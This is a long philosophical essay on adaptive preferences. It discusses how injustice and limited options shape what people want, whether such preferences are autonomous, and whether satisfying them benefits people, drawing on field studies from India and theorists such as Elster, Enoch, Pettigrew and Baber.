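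Begon uses female genital cutting to show why a single test won't serve both purposes. A woman may never have thought about her preference not to undergo it, but no government needs to investigate her. Another woman may have thought carefully and chosen to undergo it because she needs to marry and no one will marry her otherwise. Her reasoning has no obvious flaw, but a government would be wrong to treat her choice as evidence that the practice is acceptable. Governments therefore can't identify the preferences that deserve public concern just by judging how well people have thought about them.

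Begon points out that people's choices and apparent satisfaction can mislead us about their preferences, and that what they say they would want in other circumstances can be a better guide. The man in the wheelchair might say that he would visit his sister every week if the buses had ramps. This would suggest that he still wants to travel but has given up on it, and a council could find this out by adding one question to its survey.

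Someone can have a justice-adaptive preference without being irrational, so Begon's distinction answers part of the complaint that such diagnoses insult people. People also seem to think that accepting bad treatment need not be a sign of poor reasoning. *Adaptive Preferences* surveyed people about a fictional woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often thought she had adapted, but tended to see her attitude as rational, free and in keeping with who she was. Setting the story in a different culture made no difference. Some feminist theories, by contrast, hold that a woman who accepts abuse is irrational, lacks autonomy or is not being true to herself.

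We should be careful about what we infer from this, because the survey also found some tendency to blame the woman, and people's attitudes varied with their gender and politics. People who call her free may be respecting her, or they may be holding her partly responsible for the violence. In either case, the survey can show which theories most people would find strange, but not which theories are true.

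Doctors need to judge such preferences in a short meeting with someone they may never have met. *Adaptive preferences in medicine* (2026) proposes that they first try to understand how the preference came to make sense to the patient, rather than begin by evaluating it in isolation. That involves looking at the norms and material conditions that determine which options seem realistic to her, and at how she has interpreted and dealt with those pressures. For example, a cleaner who declines an operation on her painful knee may have seen her mother work through the same pain, expect to lose her job if she takes six weeks off, and take pride in never having missed a shift. A doctor who learns this will neither dismiss her refusal as ignorance nor simply record it as her choice. He can at least ask her employer for paid leave. But if she has the leave and still refuses, he won't know from her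 history how hard he should try to persuade her.

### Reopening the option

The most direct test of whether someone has adapted is to make the closed option available and ask again, as the cleaner's doctor could do by arranging the leave. This test does not work under lock-in. Researchers have come closest to carrying it out in Indian villages.

A 1993 law reserved the leadership of randomly selected village councils for women. *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (Beaman, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) uses 8,453 surveys of adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents in 495 villages. Parents generally had higher ambitions for sons than for daughters, and boys had higher ambitions than girls. In villages where the post had been reserved for a woman for two election cycles, this gap was 20% smaller among parents and 32% smaller among adolescents than in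 villages where it had never been reserved. For example, if 60% of boys and 40% of girls hoped for a professional career, a 32% reduction would shrink the gap from 20 percentage points to 13.6.

The gap in schooling between boys and girls disappeared, and girls spent less time on housework. The law selected villages for women leaders at random, so it is unlikely that the villages with women leaders were just more ambitious to begin with. Beaman and colleagues found no evidence that young women's job opportunities had changed, and concluded that the leaders mainly served as role models.

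That conclusion makes the study a slightly different test from the one the doctor could try. The law gave a few adult women access to power, which changed what a girl of thirteen had seen women do but hardly changed the jobs she could expect to get. The result is good evidence that the girls' aspirations had depended on what they thought was possible for women. It is less clear that the girls in other villages had stopped wanting careers, because low ambitions can come from resignation as well as adaptation.

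### Cable television

Television can also show people lives they have not seen, and much faster than a law can. Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, studied what happened to women's attitudes when cable television reached their villages. They had three years of interviews from 2,700 households in 180 villages, and estimated an equation of the form

y = βc + γ + δ + τX + ε.

y is a woman's answer in a given year, and c is 1 if her village has cable that year and 0 otherwise. As in the study of poverty in Germany, the equation compares each woman's answer with her own usual level, γ. It also adjusts for whatever changed for everyone that year (δ) and for things such as her income and age (X), and ε is the unexplained remainder. β is the change that came with cable. Jensen and Oster found that women became less accepting of wife-beating and less likely to want their next child to be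 a boy, and gained more say in household decisions. Some of these effects were as large as the difference associated with about five years of schooling.

In *All You Need is Cable TV?*, Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018) obtained mostly the same results from the same data but disputed what the results show. Interviewers had asked about six situations in which a husband might beat his wife, such as when she neglects the children or cooks badly. The table gives their estimates.

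| Measure | Change when cable arrived |
|---|---|
| Situations, out of six, in which beating was acceptable | −0.16 |
| The same, women with some education | −0.32 |
| The same, women with no education | −0.06 |
| Situations, out of five, leaving out a disputed question | −0.11 |
| Share of women who rejected beating in every situation | No clear change |

The average effect amounts to about one woman in six dropping one situation from her list of those that justify a beating. Women with no education, who made up 53.8% of the sample, hardly changed. They also watched less television, which may be part of the reason. Although some women accepted fewer grounds for beating, there was no sign that more women rejected it outright.

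Jensen and Oster had described the disputed question as asking about a wife whose family fails to provide expected jewellery. The interviewers had instead asked about a wife who took household money and misused it, because an alleged dowry murder was in the news. Without this question, the effect is only marginally significant. Iversen and Palmer-Jones also warn that only 21 villages got cable during the survey, too few to detect modest effects reliably, so even a significant result might be a fluke. They found mistakes and doubtful assumptions in the school enrolment data as well.

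In the World Bank's *How scientific are scientific replications?*, Berk Özler had already criticized an earlier version of this work, Iversen and Palmer-Jones's *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India*. He thought it was arbitrary to drop the question where cable had the strongest effect. He also counted 54 tests on subgroups of women, of which two or three would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Jensen and Oster replied that they had tried 18 ways of constructing the measure of attitudes to beating, and that the effect lost significance in only one.

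Özler is probably right that Jensen and Oster misdescribed the disputed question, but it still measures tolerance of beating. The finding about education is harder to dismiss. In the 2018 version, the difference in effect between women with and without schooling is significant at the 1% level for attitudes to beating and say in household decisions, though not for wanting a son. If the difference is real, exposure to other ways of life had the least effect on the women who had the fewest options to begin with. They may have adapted more deeply, or a programme about city families may have seemed irrelevant to them.

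### When people keep the old preference

On Khader's definition, if someone still prefers her old life after a better option opens, her preference often would not have been adaptive. The same would be true of many disabled people who refuse a cure. But before drawing this conclusion, we need to be sure that the option has really opened.

*When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses poor women who still preferred subordination to men after a small loan had given them a means of earning. It argues that neither Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences nor the philosopher Harriet Baber's account, on which such women choose rationally from bad options, explains these cases well. It appeals instead to people's need for recognition from others. If a woman's neighbours respect her only as an obedient wife, the loan has not given her the option of earning her own money *and* keeping their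 respect. Khader makes a similar point about women whose husbands become more violent when they start to earn. In her view, more income empowers a woman only if it leads to a more flourishing life.

An adaptive preference can also become harder to identify as time passes. A sixty-year-old who never went to school and now turns down a place has built her friendships, habits and obligations around a life without schooling, so her refusal is poor evidence of what she would have wanted at twelve.

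### A suppressed want or a new one?

Suppose a woman tells an interviewer that a husband may beat his wife for bad cooking, and two years later, after cable television has arrived, says he may not. She may have disapproved all along and only now feel able to say so, television may have changed her mind, or she may have learned what educated people from the city like to hear. Jensen and Oster found that attitudes changed within the year cable arrived. That speed fits the first explanation, since people usually need longer to form new convictions. But people can also learn the respectable answer quickly, and Iversen and Palmer-Jones see the speed as a reason to suspect that something other than cable was responsible.

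The girls in Beaman and colleagues' study are a different case. They were 11 to 15 years old, so two election cycles covered most of their childhood. Many of them probably had no earlier ambition to uncover. They formed their ambitions under women leaders, just as girls in other villages did under men.

For Sen, the want must already have been there for fearless reflection to find. On Khader's definition, it is enough that a person might change her preference in better conditions, whether she recovers an old want or acquires a new one. Khader can use this broader test because she already has a view about which preferences are bad for people. Without such a view, a change of mind after exposure would prove very little. Plenty of people who had never wanted a cigarette came to want one after seeing advertisements, and nobody thinks they had been suppressing the desire.

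Elster's test of sending the farm labourer back to the country would help here if researchers followed the same girls after their council had gone back to having male leaders. If the girls' ambitions faded, both the rise and the fall were probably adaptations to their surroundings. If their ambitions lasted, the girls would look more like people who had learned something. Researchers could also ask the girls for their reasons. A girl who says she never knew a woman could run a council has corrected a false belief, which counts in favour of her new ambition even if she hadn't missed having it before.

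## Does adapting make a person's endorsement less their own?

Khader's definition depends on whether a preference is bad for the person who has it. Other philosophers ask whether the preference is really her own. When a preference, or a choice based on it, is not fully her own, they say it has an *autonomy deficit*. A preference can have an autonomy deficit and still be good for someone, as when a hypnotist secretly gives a man a taste for vegetables.

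This matters because we usually let adults make their own mistakes. If a woman plans a foolish marriage, her friends may argue with her but not lock her in her room, because it is her life. That reason for leaving her alone looks weaker if she wants the marriage because other people mistreated her.

### Elster's three contrasts

Elster believed that adaptation undermines autonomy but character planning does not. He never defined autonomy, and instead counted desires as autonomous if they didn't come from sour grapes or a few similar processes. Colburn objects that this is circular, because we can't tell which processes to rule out until we know what autonomy is.

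He also finds that Elster contrasts adaptation with planning in three different ways, none of which works:

- *Adaptation is purely causal.* But something causes a planner's wants to change as well, unless planning somehow escapes causation.
- *Adaptation is unconscious, while planning is conscious.* But nobody decides to become hungry or sleepy, and wanting food or sleep is hardly a failure of autonomy.
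- *Drives shape adaptive preferences, while second-order desires shape planned ones.* But the philosopher Marilyn Friedman describes a wife who wants to have only obedient desires, and who therefore suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. She may want to be obedient only because her society offers so little to independent women.

The contrasts also conflict. If the wife suppresses her wish without noticing, she is adapting by one contrast and planning by another. Someone who is always hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more is also hard to classify, because she plans consciously but does so to satisfy a drive.

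### Covert influence

Colburn's repair starts from a fuller idea of autonomy, in which a person decides for herself what is valuable and lives accordingly. She need not reflect much, as long as she would judge her pursuits valuable if she did, and nothing would prevent that judgement from being hers. *Covert influence*, for example, would prevent it. An influence on a preference is covert if it can explain the preference only while the person doesn't know about it.

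Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. People who had no desire for ice cream when they sat down now want some, and they suppose this is because it is delicious. Colburn thinks that if they find out about the advertisements, their explanation has to change. Some will find their own reasons for wanting ice cream, and others will disown the desire and feel it as an unwelcome craving. By contrast, the hormone that makes you hungry influences you unconsciously but not covertly, because you can learn exactly which hormone it is and go on being hungry for the same reason.

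The fox says he doesn't want the grapes because they are sour, but he believes this only because he can't reach them. If he realized that, he could no longer use their sourness to explain what he wants, so the influence is covert. A character planner knows from the start why her wants are changing. (She may even choose covert means, for example by asking an expert in hidden persuasion to work on her.)

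The test is less convincing for a fox who has lost his taste for grapes without forming any false belief about them. He might learn why he lost it and still not want grapes, for the same reason as before. Adaptation seems to be covert only when the new preference rests on a belief or reason that the person would give up on learning how the preference formed, though Colburn says it is always covert.

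Suppose a woman runs a shop in a country whose medical schools have never admitted women. She tells a friend that she would probably have wanted to be a doctor if she could have been one, and that she came to love the shop because it was open to her. She would still choose the shop over medicine. Her preference is adaptive on Pettigrew's definition, which applies whether or not she noticed the process. But the influence is not covert, because she knows why she prefers the shop and that explanation still holds. Colburn claims only that a preference must be free of covert influence to be a person's own, and leaves open whether this is enough. His account therefore gives us no reason to doubt that the shopkeeper's preference is autonomous, but it doesn't establish that it is.

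That seems right about her self-knowledge, but it makes the medical schools' ban irrelevant. The philosopher David Zimmerman, whom Colburn cites, similarly worried that Elster could not distinguish character planning from *self-abnegation*, in which a person with very few options deliberately tries to get rid of the desires that make her unhappy. She does this knowingly, so covert influence can't be the difference.

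Colburn admits that his repair will not persuade people who understand autonomy differently. He replies that people who don't value autonomy at all would have to explain why adaptation is a problem. Khader could answer that some adaptive preferences leave people malnourished.

### Injustice in the history of a preference

The shopkeeper's ban would matter a great deal on Enoch's view in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020). His main example is a woman in a patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. He separates two values that people call autonomy. *Sovereignty* is having the final word, and *nonalienation* is living by one's own deep commitments. The woman has sovereignty, because nobody overrules her about what she eats. But Enoch doubts that her commitment to going hungry is her own in the sense that makes nonalienation valuable.

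Enoch thinks a conflict among her desires doesn't explain the problem, because she may approve of her preference wholeheartedly. In his view, that would only show how deeply she is oppressed. The problem also isn't simply that she prefers something bad. Another woman might make the same sacrifice out of love, in a society that didn't expect it, and Enoch sees no failure of autonomy there. Conversely, he thinks that if we used unjust means to replace a man's bad preferences with good ones, the good ones would still not be fully the man's own.

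Enoch's answer depends on the history of the preference. He proposes that a preference has an autonomy deficit if an injustice towards the person shaped it in the appropriate way. The deficit is larger if the injustice was more serious or played a larger part. He presents this as one of several sources of autonomy deficits, not as a definition of autonomy.

Enoch and Colburn therefore disagree about the fox. Nobody wronged him, so his preference has no deficit of the kind Enoch describes, though Enoch agrees that the grapes being unavailable is a poor reason to think less of them. Enoch's verdict would be different if the fox had been entitled to the grapes and someone had taken them away.

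The words "in the appropriate way" are there because of cases like this one. A kidnapper locks a man in a room for years with a piano and not much else. The man comes to love playing, and still loves it after his release. The injustice is part of the history of his preference, but Enoch thinks it is incidental and the love of playing is the man's own. He admits that he can't say exactly what makes an injustice incidental, and relies on our recognizing such cases when we see them.

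On this account, closing an option does damage only because it is unjust. Unjust propaganda could presumably do the same damage while leaving every option open. *False Consciousness for Liberals* thus gives some support to the complaint in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) that philosophers have focused too much on adaptation itself.

### What follows from a deficit

Enoch concludes that, to the extent that injustice shaped a preference, respect for the person's autonomy gives us less reason, and perhaps no reason, to leave her choices alone. He calls this conclusion dangerous. In his example about consent, the teenager who gave up composing for philosophy tells a friend to take her musical instruments. The friend may take them if the teenager changed her mind because she lacked talent, but if someone had lied to her about her talent, her permission may not have its full force,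 even if the friend had nothing to do with the lie.

Even if there is less reason not to interfere with someone's choice, interfering still needs its own justification. Interventions often fail or do harm, and outsiders can seldom be sure how much an injustice contributed to what someone wants. A person may also have simply chosen the best of several bad options, which Enoch does not count as adaptation. He thinks taking her best option away would add insult to injury, but he also denies that her choice excuses anyone for the lack of better ones. For example, a woman may agree to become a man's third wife rather than stay single without agreeing to have only those two options.

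A person can also make a preference her own later. Enoch suggests that she may have to understand how injustice shaped the preference and then endorse it, and that injustice must not have shaped the endorsement too. The shopkeeper might meet this requirement if she thinks the ban was wrong and has asked herself what she would have done without it. If she believes that medicine is not suitable work for a woman, she probably has not met it. The requirement is sensible, but someone who has lived under the same injustice all her life will find it hard to meet.

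Enoch concedes that if injustice is widespread, many of our preferences are not fully autonomous. He regards this as a sad fact about politics rather than a fault in his theory. That is a fair reply, but the test is then less useful for deciding whose choices to respect, since most people would fail it to some degree.

### Judging the options

Critics of the idea of adaptive preferences complain that it treats adults like children who don't know what is good for them. Terlazzo, in *Adaptive preferences and children's options*, tries to answer this complaint by assessing the options a person had rather than the one she prefers. For a preference to be autonomous, she must have formed it after exposure to alternatives that were valuable and *live*, which means roughly that she could realistically imagine taking them up.

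Two women might both believe that a husband should make all of the family's decisions. One grew up among couples of many kinds and could easily have married a man who wanted an equal. The other never met a wife who decided anything. Terlazzo would fully defer only to the first woman's preference. Because she doesn't rule out any preference in advance, she can criticize the second woman's circumstances without declaring that no sensible person would live that way.

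Enoch says that he follows Terlazzo, but their tests can give different results. If a village is so remote that its people have only ever known fishing, they may lack valuable alternatives although nobody has wronged them. Their preference for fishing then falls short by Terlazzo's test but not by Enoch's. The results can be reversed when a university rejects a rich man because of his religion and he comes to prefer one of the many other good careers open to him. Terlazzo seems closer to the truth about the villagers, if the question is how far they chose their way of life. It is less clear why the alternatives must be valuable. Someone who thinks hard about two equally worthless religious sects before joining one has surely made up her own mind.

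Terlazzo also argues that adults and children need different treatment. An adult has already formed her preferences, and we should respect her even when they are adaptive. A child is still forming hers, so we can prevent the problem by giving her better options to consider.

### Can oppression produce a preference that is one's own?

Pettigrew agrees with Enoch that a preference's history matters, and that a preference can be flawed because of oppression in that history. But he denies that oppression always makes a preference less the person's own. His main counterexample is a gay man who joined an activist group only because he could not fight his society's homophobia alone, and who came to value the shared work for its own sake. This preference fails Enoch's test because oppression shaped it directly, yet Pettigrew hesitates to say that the man's choices are not his own when he acts on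 it.

Enoch can't easily dismiss the injustice as incidental, like the kidnapping in the piano case, because the man values working with others *against* the oppression. Enoch could reply that the man has since made the preference his own, which is plausible because an activist presumably understands the injustice he is fighting. But this reply implies that the preference had a deficit until the man reflected on where it came from. It seems more natural to say that the preference never had a deficit, and that he learned the worth of collective action by taking part in it.

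In Pettigrew's other counterexample, a society believes that men are innately wise. It lets boys grow up without criticism or restriction but corrects girls whenever they are selfish, cruel or violent. As a result, the men end up with rotten values and the women with sound ones. The society is unjust to the women because it treats them as less capable of governing themselves. Still, Pettigrew is reluctant to say that their preferences lack autonomy.

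This case is weaker. The girls would have formed much the same values if fair-minded parents had raised them the same way, so Enoch could call the injustice incidental. Pettigrew also emphasizes that the women's preferences are better than the men's, but good values can come from a process that bypasses a person's judgement. Enoch made that point about using unjust means to improve a man's preferences, and that point is at least as plausible as Pettigrew's reaction to the women.

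### A society that satisfies the wants it creates

Pettigrew's second objection concerns how we decide whether a society is unjust. In one imagined society, the roles open to women involve caring for others, while those open to men reward pursuing their own interests. Women become fairly altruistic and men fairly self-centred, though neither to an extreme. Nothing is wrong with what they want, and everyone gets it because the society has produced the wants that its roles satisfy.

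Whether this society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether the wants it satisfies are people's own. If they are, we would be reluctant to call it oppressive. If pressure has produced wants that are not really theirs, satisfying those wants does little to excuse the society. Enoch's test, however, runs in the other direction:

1. The society is oppressive if the preferences it satisfies are not autonomous.
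2. The preferences are not autonomous if an oppressive society shaped them.

We can consistently say that the society is oppressive and its members' preferences are not their own, or that it is not oppressive and their preferences are their own. More information about the society wouldn't help us choose. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact of the matter, because whether the society is oppressive depends on whether the preferences are its members' own, and vice versa. Enoch had rejected the idea that harmony among a person's desires makes them autonomous, since deep oppression can also produce such harmony. Pettigrew raises the same objection against Enoch, but about harmony between people's desires and their society.

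Enoch anticipated part of this objection. He says that the injustice that shapes a preference can't consist merely in the damage to autonomy that it is supposed to explain, so he would have to find something else wrong with the society. If a law keeps women out of the self-interested roles, many people would say that it wrongs them whatever they have come to want, and the explanation is then no longer circular. The objection is more serious for someone who thinks that societies wrong people only by frustrating their autonomous preferences, or if no law or threat keeps anyone out and women simply never consider those roles.

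Terlazzo's test avoids this particular circle, as long as we can judge whether a role is valuable without first knowing whether people's preferences for it are autonomous. We could ask whether the women had valuable alternatives that they could imagine taking up. But we would still have to decide whether a choice among nursing, teaching and motherhood is varied enough.

### Room to make up one's own mind

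In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, Pettigrew (2026) proposes that when unjust social pressure shapes a preference, what matters is the mechanism by which it does so. He explains the idea with three cases in a version for general readers, published under the same title on the Blog of the APA.

In the first, a woman offers a visitor an ornament he has admired. She always wants other people to have what they want, because her family punished her whenever she sought anything for herself. Her generosity is real, perhaps because someone who only pretended to be generous might slip up and be punished again. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong to take the ornament, though less wrong than taking it without an offer.

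Another person agrees to an operation that may cure or kill him. Without it, he will become too ill to work. Books, schools and parents have taught him all his life that only productive lives are valuable, so he would rather risk death. Pettigrew doubts that this consent is fully effective either.

In the remaining case, Holt never wanted children but has one because of pressure from a partner and from a society that penalizes the childless. Looking after the child changes Holt's view of parenthood, and games that once seemed dull and repetitive come to seem like a way to bond. If Holt later agrees to have another child, Pettigrew regards this consent as fully effective, even though the new preference would not have formed without the earlier injustice.

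He explains the difference by how much room and what resources each mechanism leaves people to make up their own minds. The woman with the ornament has little room because of threats of punishment. The patient may have room to think but lacks resources, because he has come across hardly any other view of what makes a life worthwhile. Holt had no fair choice about becoming a parent, but was then free to decide what to think of it, and could do so by paying attention to parenthood itself. Involuntary hypnosis would leave no room at all.

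This proposal fits the activist well. Oppression pushed him into the group, but he came to value the work by doing it. It fits less well with Pettigrew's earlier case of girls whose society corrects them for selfishness. Punishment shaped their values, as it did those of the woman with the ornament, yet Pettigrew was reluctant to say that the girls had no autonomy. Perhaps their parents also gave them reasons, and left them freer to disagree as they grew up. If so, the same upbringing could give one child values of her own and leave another afraid to question hers.

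It may also be hard to tell whether attention caused Holt's change of mind. Holt did something unwelcome under pressure and then came to approve of it, much like the students who wrote essays in favour of higher tuition fees. Holt may have discovered what is good about being a parent, or may have needed to believe that the sacrifice was worth it, and either could feel like seeing the child more clearly.

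The shopkeeper raises a further difficulty, because she prefers one life *to another*. She has had thirty years behind the counter to attend to the shop, so her love of it may well be her own, but she has not learned much there about being a doctor. Holt had lived without a child and could compare the two lives from experience, at least up to a point. The shopkeeper could learn more about medicine by reading about it or talking to women who practise it abroad. Without that, she can know that she loves the shop and still have little basis for ranking it above medicine.

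## Is it good for people to get what they have been led to want?

Whether it is good for people to get what they have adapted to wanting is a question about well-being. Even if a woman's love of her shop is entirely her own, she might have had a better life as a doctor. The question is hard partly because people who adapt rank the same lives differently before and after they adapt.

In an invented case, Ruth is a twenty-year-old student in a city, where she chooses her own work and friends. Her family then makes her move to a remote village to keep house for relatives. By thirty, she has grown fond of village life and would not go back to the city even if she could. The table shows two ratings out of ten for each life, the first based on what she wanted at twenty and the second on what she wants at thirty.

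| | Open life in the city | Restricted life in the village |
|---|---|---|
| By her earlier wants | 8 | 3 |
| By her adapted wants | 4 | 7 |

By her earlier wants, the village is five points worse than the city. By her adapted wants, it is three points better. We could also rate each life by the wants she has while living it. She had an 8 in the city and now has a 7 in the village, so a move that she dreaded has cost her only one point. (This assumes that an 8 at twenty and a 7 at thirty are on the same scale, which nobody can check directly.)

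If we always go by a person's current wants, each life looks best to the person living it. By that standard, Ruth should stay in the city at twenty and in the village at thirty. A government that measured welfare this way would have a reason to leave people wherever they had settled, however they got there.

### Elster on the Industrial Revolution

Elster discussed a similar problem in historians' long debate over whether the Industrial Revolution made ordinary people in Britain better off. He considered the possibility that people's wants grew faster than their means of satisfying them, so that workers were richer than their grandparents but more frustrated.

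Suppose, using invented numbers, that the grandparents would have rated village life 6 and life in an industrial town 8, while the workers rate the village 3 and the town 5. Both generations rank the town higher, but the grandparents lived in the village and the workers live in the town, so satisfaction has fallen from 6 to 5. If the grandparents were content only because they could hope for nothing else, then on Elster's view of adaptation their contentment is a poor argument against industrialization.

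Ruth's case is harder than the workers' because her two rankings differ on which life is better. In the workers' case, both generations share a ranking, so we can follow it and ignore the fall in the workers' satisfaction.

### Contentment and the experience machine

A hedonist doesn't need to choose between Ruth's rankings, because on his theory what she wants matters only through its effect on how she feels. Let the numbers stand for how good her life feels in a given year. If she spends five years in the village at 3, while she adjusts, and thirty-five years at 7, her total is

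5 × 3 + 35 × 7 = 260.

Forty years in the city at 8 would have given her 320, so the move was bad for her. But the hedonist counts her later contentment in full, so his verdict depends on how content she becomes. If she had adapted so well that the village felt like a 9, her total would have been 330, and he would have to say that her family benefited her by moving her against her will.

The standard objection to hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone attached to it might believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes on her brain. If feelings were all that mattered, we would have every reason to plug in for life. Nozick thought most of us would refuse, because we want to do certain things and be a certain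 kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

A hedonist may reply that people refuse the machine mainly because they prefer the life they know. Someone who loved her husband and children might well want to stay in the machine if she learned that she had been there all along. This suspicion is reasonable, since Ruth's rankings also favour whichever life she is living.

Ruth's life in the village is not much like life in the machine, though, because her friends are real and she really does run the house. Nozick's example suggests that contentment isn't the only thing that matters, but it doesn't show that Ruth lacks any of the other things. It applies more directly to a woman who is content only because she wrongly believes that her husband respects her.

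### Counting what she actually wants

Desire-satisfaction theorists can explain why people refuse the machine, since most people want real friends, but they still have to say which of Ruth's wants count. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three versions of the theory. *Actual*-preference theories count the preferences people happen to have. *Ideal*-preference theories count those they would have with complete information and unlimited mental abilities. *Informed*-preference theories, which he defends, are less demanding than ideal ones. They require accurate information about the options and some consistency, such as not preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but a preference can count even if it falls somewhat short of these requirements.

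On an actual-preference theory, Ruth at thirty is better off in the village. Critics say that such theories also have to count obviously bad choices as good for the person who makes them. For example, a thirsty man wants to drink from a river without knowing that the water will make him ill. In *The problem of defective desires*, Heathwood (2005) defends these theories against this kind of objection. A defender can say that the drink is good for the man in one way, because he gets something he wants, but bad for him overall, because illness frustrates other, stronger desires.

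This defence works well as long as the bad choice frustrates other desires the person has. Ruth may have no such desires if she has adapted so thoroughly that everything else she wants fits village life.

*Subjectivism* about well-being is the broader view that things are good for a person because of her attitudes to them. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues that subjectivists shouldn't try to remove adapted attitudes by imagining people in ideal conditions, and that they can still explain why the well-being of people who have adapted involves more than getting what they have adapted to. The second claim is plausible when adaptation is incomplete. If Ruth still borrows every book she can find and envies a cousin at university, a theorist who counts everything she wants will notice that something is missing. But he will notice less as she adapts more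 completely, which is a problem for the view if complete adaptation is the worst case.

### Would better information help?

Information would help a woman who liked the village only because she had heard that students in the city starve. Ruth has lived in the city and knows what she left, so there may be nothing to correct.

The philosopher Anita Superson argues in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005) that women's slavish desires can pass the usual tests, which require a person to have full information and be free of psychosis. For example, a wife who wants above all to obey her husband may know plenty about marriages between equals and think they are not for her. Superson therefore adds a condition inspired by Immanuel Kant, arguing that it is irrational for anyone who appreciates her own equal worth to adopt such a desire.

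The condition deals with the case of the obedient wife, but only by introducing a moral view about what people are worth, as Nussbaum thought desire theorists would have to. It may not apply to Ruth, who could consider herself anyone's equal and still have grown fond of the village. The condition also concerns which desires it is rational to adopt. Satisfying a desire that someone should not have adopted could still be better for her than leaving it unsatisfied.

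Some theorists ask what a fully informed Ruth would want for Ruth as she actually is, to avoid imposing the tastes of a much better informed person who might hardly resemble her. But the informed Ruth would know that the actual Ruth, with her present wants, would rate the city only 4 and the village 7, so she might well advise her to stay in the village.

Fumagalli mentions adaptation only as a difficulty for actual-preference theories, but one of his replies in defence of informed-preference theories bears on Ruth. Critics such as Sugden complain that informed-preference theories assume a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each of us, whose consistent preferences we could discover by clearing away our mistakes. Fumagalli answers that the theories need no such agent, and illustrates this with a method developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They count one option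 as clearly better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice varies with circumstances that don't themselves affect her welfare, they treat it as indeterminate which option is better for her, unless some of her choices rest on a demonstrable mistake about the options.

If we treat Ruth's history as one of those circumstances, we can't reach a verdict with this method. She would choose the city at twenty and the village at thirty, and neither choice need be a mistake. This may be the right result, but it doesn't much help someone who wanted to use the theory to determine whether her family had harmed her.

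Fumagalli also considers the more basic objection that even a well-informed preference for something doesn't make it good for a person. He replies that people with well-informed and consistent preferences tend to do better when they get what they prefer, and that other theories of welfare have disputed cases too. Both points are fair defences of the general approach, but they don't settle what to say about a person whose informed preference has reversed.

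### Lists and how to justify them

An objective-list theorist can set both rankings aside. If knowledge and control over one's surroundings are good for people, Ruth was better off in those respects in the city, and coming to like the village did not restore what she lost. The theorist can also put enjoyment on the list and count her contentment as good for her. He still has to weigh her losses against her gains, such as closer friendships, and justify the list.

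Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, complains that even the items everyone likes are unclear when applied. Nussbaum's list includes a human life of normal length, but in a rich country that now means about 85 years, which would have been abnormally long for most of history. It also includes living with concern for nature, which is easier for someone with houseplants than for a farmer whose animals are being killed by an endangered predator. Some of this complaint is about how to divide scarce resources, which Baber accepts that her own theory doesn't settle either. But if a list is vague about how much of each good is enough, we often can't use it to tell whether a contented person is missing anything important.

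Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, suggests finding out which goods people need by looking at where adaptation fails. People who learn that nothing they do makes any difference become passive and unhappy instead of coming to enjoy being powerless. Psychologists call this *learned helplessness*. It suggests that everybody needs some control over their life, whatever they say they want.

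This suggestion has the advantage of relying on evidence rather than on a philosopher's taste. We can use it to add things to a list, but not to detect the losses that people adapt to most easily. If girls who never went to school grew up perfectly content, their contentment would give us no reason to put schooling on the list, and Sen and Nussbaum were worried about such girls.

### Baber on wanting and yearning

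Baber thinks we can explain why deprived people are badly off without a list of goods, because most of them never stopped preferring something better. She uses "desire" for a feeling, such as a craving, that causes frustration if unsatisfied, and "preference" for a disposition to choose one thing over another given adequate information. For example, Baber is on a diet and has trained herself not to crave bread and cheese. She walks past them in the supermarket, but she would still choose them over tofu if they didn't make her gain weight.

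She ranks the possibilities for Jayamma, who hauled bricks for less than the men earned, as follows:

1. a better job, without frustration
2. her present job, without frustration
3. her present job, with frustration

By not dwelling on her pay, Jayamma avoids wanting more and not getting it. Baber considers this sensible and thinks it is the best Jayamma can do. But Jayamma would be better off still if she wanted higher pay and got it, which is why improving a life is usually better than adjusting to it. If well-being were only the absence of unsatisfied cravings, adjusting would do just as well.

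Baber adds that preferences show which of two lives is better for someone, not whether either is good. A woman who stays with a violent husband to avoid homelessness may be better off than if she left, but still very badly off.

On this view, we should ask whether Ruth would take the city if somebody offered it. If she would, the second row of her table is wrong, because she still prefers the city and has only stopped yearning for it. Baber supports her view with a case that Nussbaum used for the opposite purpose. Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who apparently felt no anger about their condition until a government programme encouraged them to demand clean water and electricity. Nussbaum thought the programme had challenged their entrenched preferences. Baber doubts that they had ever preferred dirty water, and thinks they learned that protest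 might work.

She is surely right about the water, but her explanation is less convincing for things that people have to learn to value. On her definition, a student who has never heard of Sanskrit may already prefer it to Spanish, if the student would choose it after learning about it. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish a want that information creates from one that was there all along.

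Baber accepts that preferences sometimes change. During a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, several hostages became attached to the robbers and rejected the government's help. One hostage, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the Swedish prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers, and she later became friends with one of them. Baber thinks such cases are as rare among deprived women as among hostages. If Ruth's preferences have changed in this way, so that she would turn down the city even with full information, Baber's theory implies that the village is now better for her.

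### Bruckner's test

Other defenders of adaptation accept that people's preferences really change, and argue that the new ones deserve as much weight as any others. The philosopher Donald Bruckner proposed that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. As Breakey explains, Bruckner's test is whether she could keep the preference autonomously, whether or not she acquired it autonomously.

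Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. She is now free of them and still loves the game. If somebody banned her from playing, she would lose something important to her, even though her parents forced the game on her. Even someone who thinks her preference is not fully autonomous can agree that satisfying it is good for her.

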